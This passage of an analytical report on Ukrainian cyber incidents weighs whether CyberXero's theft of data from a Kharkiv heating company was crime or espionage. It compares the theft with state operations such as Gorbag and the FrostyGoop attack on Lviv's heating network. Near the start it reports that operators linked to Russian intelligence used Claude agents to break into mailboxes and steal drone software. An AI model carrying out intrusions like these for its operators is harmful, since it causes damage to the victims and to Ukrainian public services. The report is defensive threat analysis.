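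The closest comparison is with the operators Anthropic describes, because they also used Claude agents. Anthropic says they are consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK link that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The operators targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and scanned the email and remote-access systems of over two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

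The attackers exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. They also took over WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Their targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. To reach travellers connected with Ukraine, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic.

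The same group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Spies also take large personal databases, so the size and type of the Kharkiv file do not prove that a criminal took it. But the group took the identity records along with a lot of government and military material, and nothing similar has come to light in CyberXero's folder.

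UAC-0099 is closer to CyberXero in its targets. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian-aligned spies upgrade malware used in attacks on Ukrainian transport, energy firms*, reports that the Slovak security company ESET believes the group probably works in Russia's interests. ESET found the group's malware, MatchBoil, at several transport companies in summer 2025, at a manufacturer that December and at an energy company in June 2026. All the infections it saw were in Ukraine.

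MatchBoil usually arrives through a link in a phishing email. It collects information about the computer and can download other programs, including one that steals browser passwords and files from the desktop. UAC-0099 keeps improving it, though one version displays a fake daily planner with a typo in its window title. The Hacker News' *UAC-0099 Targets Ukrainian Government Personnel With ASHVEIN RAT Hiding Commands in HTML* (2026) reports that another security company, TrendAI, has linked the group to a further program for theft and remote control. UAC-0099 has repeatedly attacked Ukrainian targets with its own malware for years, while CyberXero used widely available tools and attacked whatever was vulnerable in several countries.

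The known targets of Gorbag, which ESET made public in autumn 2026, show what a spy might look for in a place like Kharkiv. About a quarter are police and judicial bodies. Another quarter are local authorities, mostly city councils near the front (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes*). Councils often hold unpublished assessments of damage to critical infrastructure and estimates of repair times, which could show Russian forces how well their strikes worked.

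*Gorbag* (Schaeffer, 2026), an ESET researcher's summary of the Gorbag case, describes a mission built on one-time data theft. This also weakens a common test, which assumes that spies stay in a network for months while thieves take what they can and leave. A single copy of the heating database, with no sign of a longer stay, would therefore not rule out espionage.

| Operation | Apparent aim | Targets | Data taken | Main grounds for the attribution |
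|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXero | Money | Websites and shops worldwide, Ukrainian energy companies and utilities | Customer records and login entries | The operator's own files, which SOCRadar examined |
| Group consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Espionage | Governments, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mailboxes, private messages, drone software, identity records | Activity on Claude, choice of targets, a match with public reporting |
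| UAC-0099 | Espionage | Ukrainian government, transport, manufacturing and energy | Computer details, passwords, files | Malware that ESET and CERT-UA have followed for years |
| Gorbag | Espionage | Ukrainian courts, police, councils and defence bodies, a hub for military aid | Documents, email, passwords, VPN settings | A close fit between its targets and Russia's war aims |

The attributions in the last three rows differ in strength. ESET calls Gorbag "Russia-aligned", which means that the group's work serves Russian interests but does not identify an agency. The Midnight Blizzard case is firmer because Microsoft had separately described the same attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, while no second investigation has backed up SOCRadar's account of CyberXero.

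### Earlier attacks that stopped services

Cyberattacks on Ukrainian civilian services have done far more immediate damage than anything reported about CyberXero. On 12 December 2023, hackers brought down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million subscribers. Customers lost phone service and mobile internet, and air-raid warnings failed in some places. Kyivstar restored its services in stages, finishing on 20 December. The SBU blamed Sandworm and said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May.

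The attack on Lviv's heating network in January 2024 is the closest comparison with Kharkiv. The security company Dragos found that attackers had used malware it named FrostyGoop, which sends commands to industrial controllers. The controllers began to work from false measurements, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating and hot water for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos did not attribute the attack to any state.

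The Lviv attackers probably entered through an internet-facing router in April 2023 and planted a web shell within days. They collected passwords that autumn and cut the heat nine months after breaking in. If someone followed the same schedule from the start of CyberXero's known activity in July 2026, the disruption would come in April 2027, so an uneventful autumn is poor evidence that nobody kept access to the Kharkiv company.

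On 19 December 2024, attackers hit the state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. According to the security company LevelBlue, the attack affected about 60 databases and made property and identification records inaccessible for days. The ministry was still restoring registers in January. The pro-Russian group XakNet, which LevelBlue connects to two hacking groups in the GRU, claimed to have erased everything, including backups in Poland. The ministry recovered the registers, so the claim was exaggerated.

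No report links CyberXero to any interruption of heat, power or another public service. Officials attributed the loss of heat in Kharkiv homes in the autumn of 2026 to Russian strikes on power plants. The December attack on DTEK's Kyiv website had a more visible effect than the data theft. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Russian hackers named in attack on Kyiv electricity utility website* (2026) reports that the attack disrupted a service residents used to cope with long power cuts, although nothing suggested that the attackers had reached the systems that control electricity.

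National statistics do not capture these differences in harm. CERT-UA recorded 3,137 incidents in the first half of 2026, up 8%, but this figure does not measure the number of victims or the damage. The destruction of an operator's network can count as one incident, and so can a much smaller break-in. The count also includes only incidents that CERT-UA learned of, so it may rise because more organizations are reporting attacks or because CERT-UA is finding more of them.

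### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

SOCRadar may already have the most useful evidence in the operator's session logs. Instructions to the agents to find customer databases and payment systems would support the financial explanation, while requests for boiler plant diagrams, repair schedules or the names of military customers would support the view that the theft was part of the war. SOCRadar could publish a few such instructions without naming the heating company.

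Identifying a buyer would help even more, especially if investigators could establish when the buyer became involved. A buyer who requested access to particular Ukrainian energy companies before the operator studied them would look like someone giving orders, but one who answered an advertisement afterwards would not, even if they worked for Russian intelligence. Chats, forum posts and payments on the operation's money-making servers could show whether theoperator's research or the buyer's involvement came first.

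Later intrusions could reveal a buyer who left no such record. A ransomware demand at one of the four organizations within a few weeks would be consistent with a sale like those in CloudSEK's case. The victims also need to watch for intruders returning more quietly, as SSSCIP has documented.

Russian state groups have compromised the same machines before. TechSpot reports that ESET found malware from Turla, one of Russia's most technically advanced espionage groups, on four Ukrainian machines that another group, Gamaredon, had also compromised. ESET also suspects that Gorbag may pass stolen passwords and documents to other hackers, but has not established this.

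Finding a second intruder at the heating company would not prove that CyberXero sold its access, because two attackers can independently use the same unpatched flaw. It would be much stronger evidence if a state group logged in through an account that CyberXero created, or used a web shell whose password only CyberXero had known. The company can check for this only if it saved the account's details and the web shell's files before removing them.

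TrendAI's *Earth Sirrush* connects a Russia-aligned group's campaigns through shared code, reused files and server patterns, even though the group kept changing its tools. But a single match of this kind can mislead. Gorbag adapted one of its tools from public code, and a cloud provider may give the same internet address to a new customer a month later. A private encryption key found on both CyberXero's workstation and a known spy group's server would be far harder to explain as coincidence.

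An arrest, particularly in Russia, might not show whether the theft was crime or part of the war. Recorded Future judged that Russia probably took some earlier actions against cybercriminals to counter accusations that the state cooperated with them. A trial elsewhere would be more informative if the evidence included the operator's messages and payment records.
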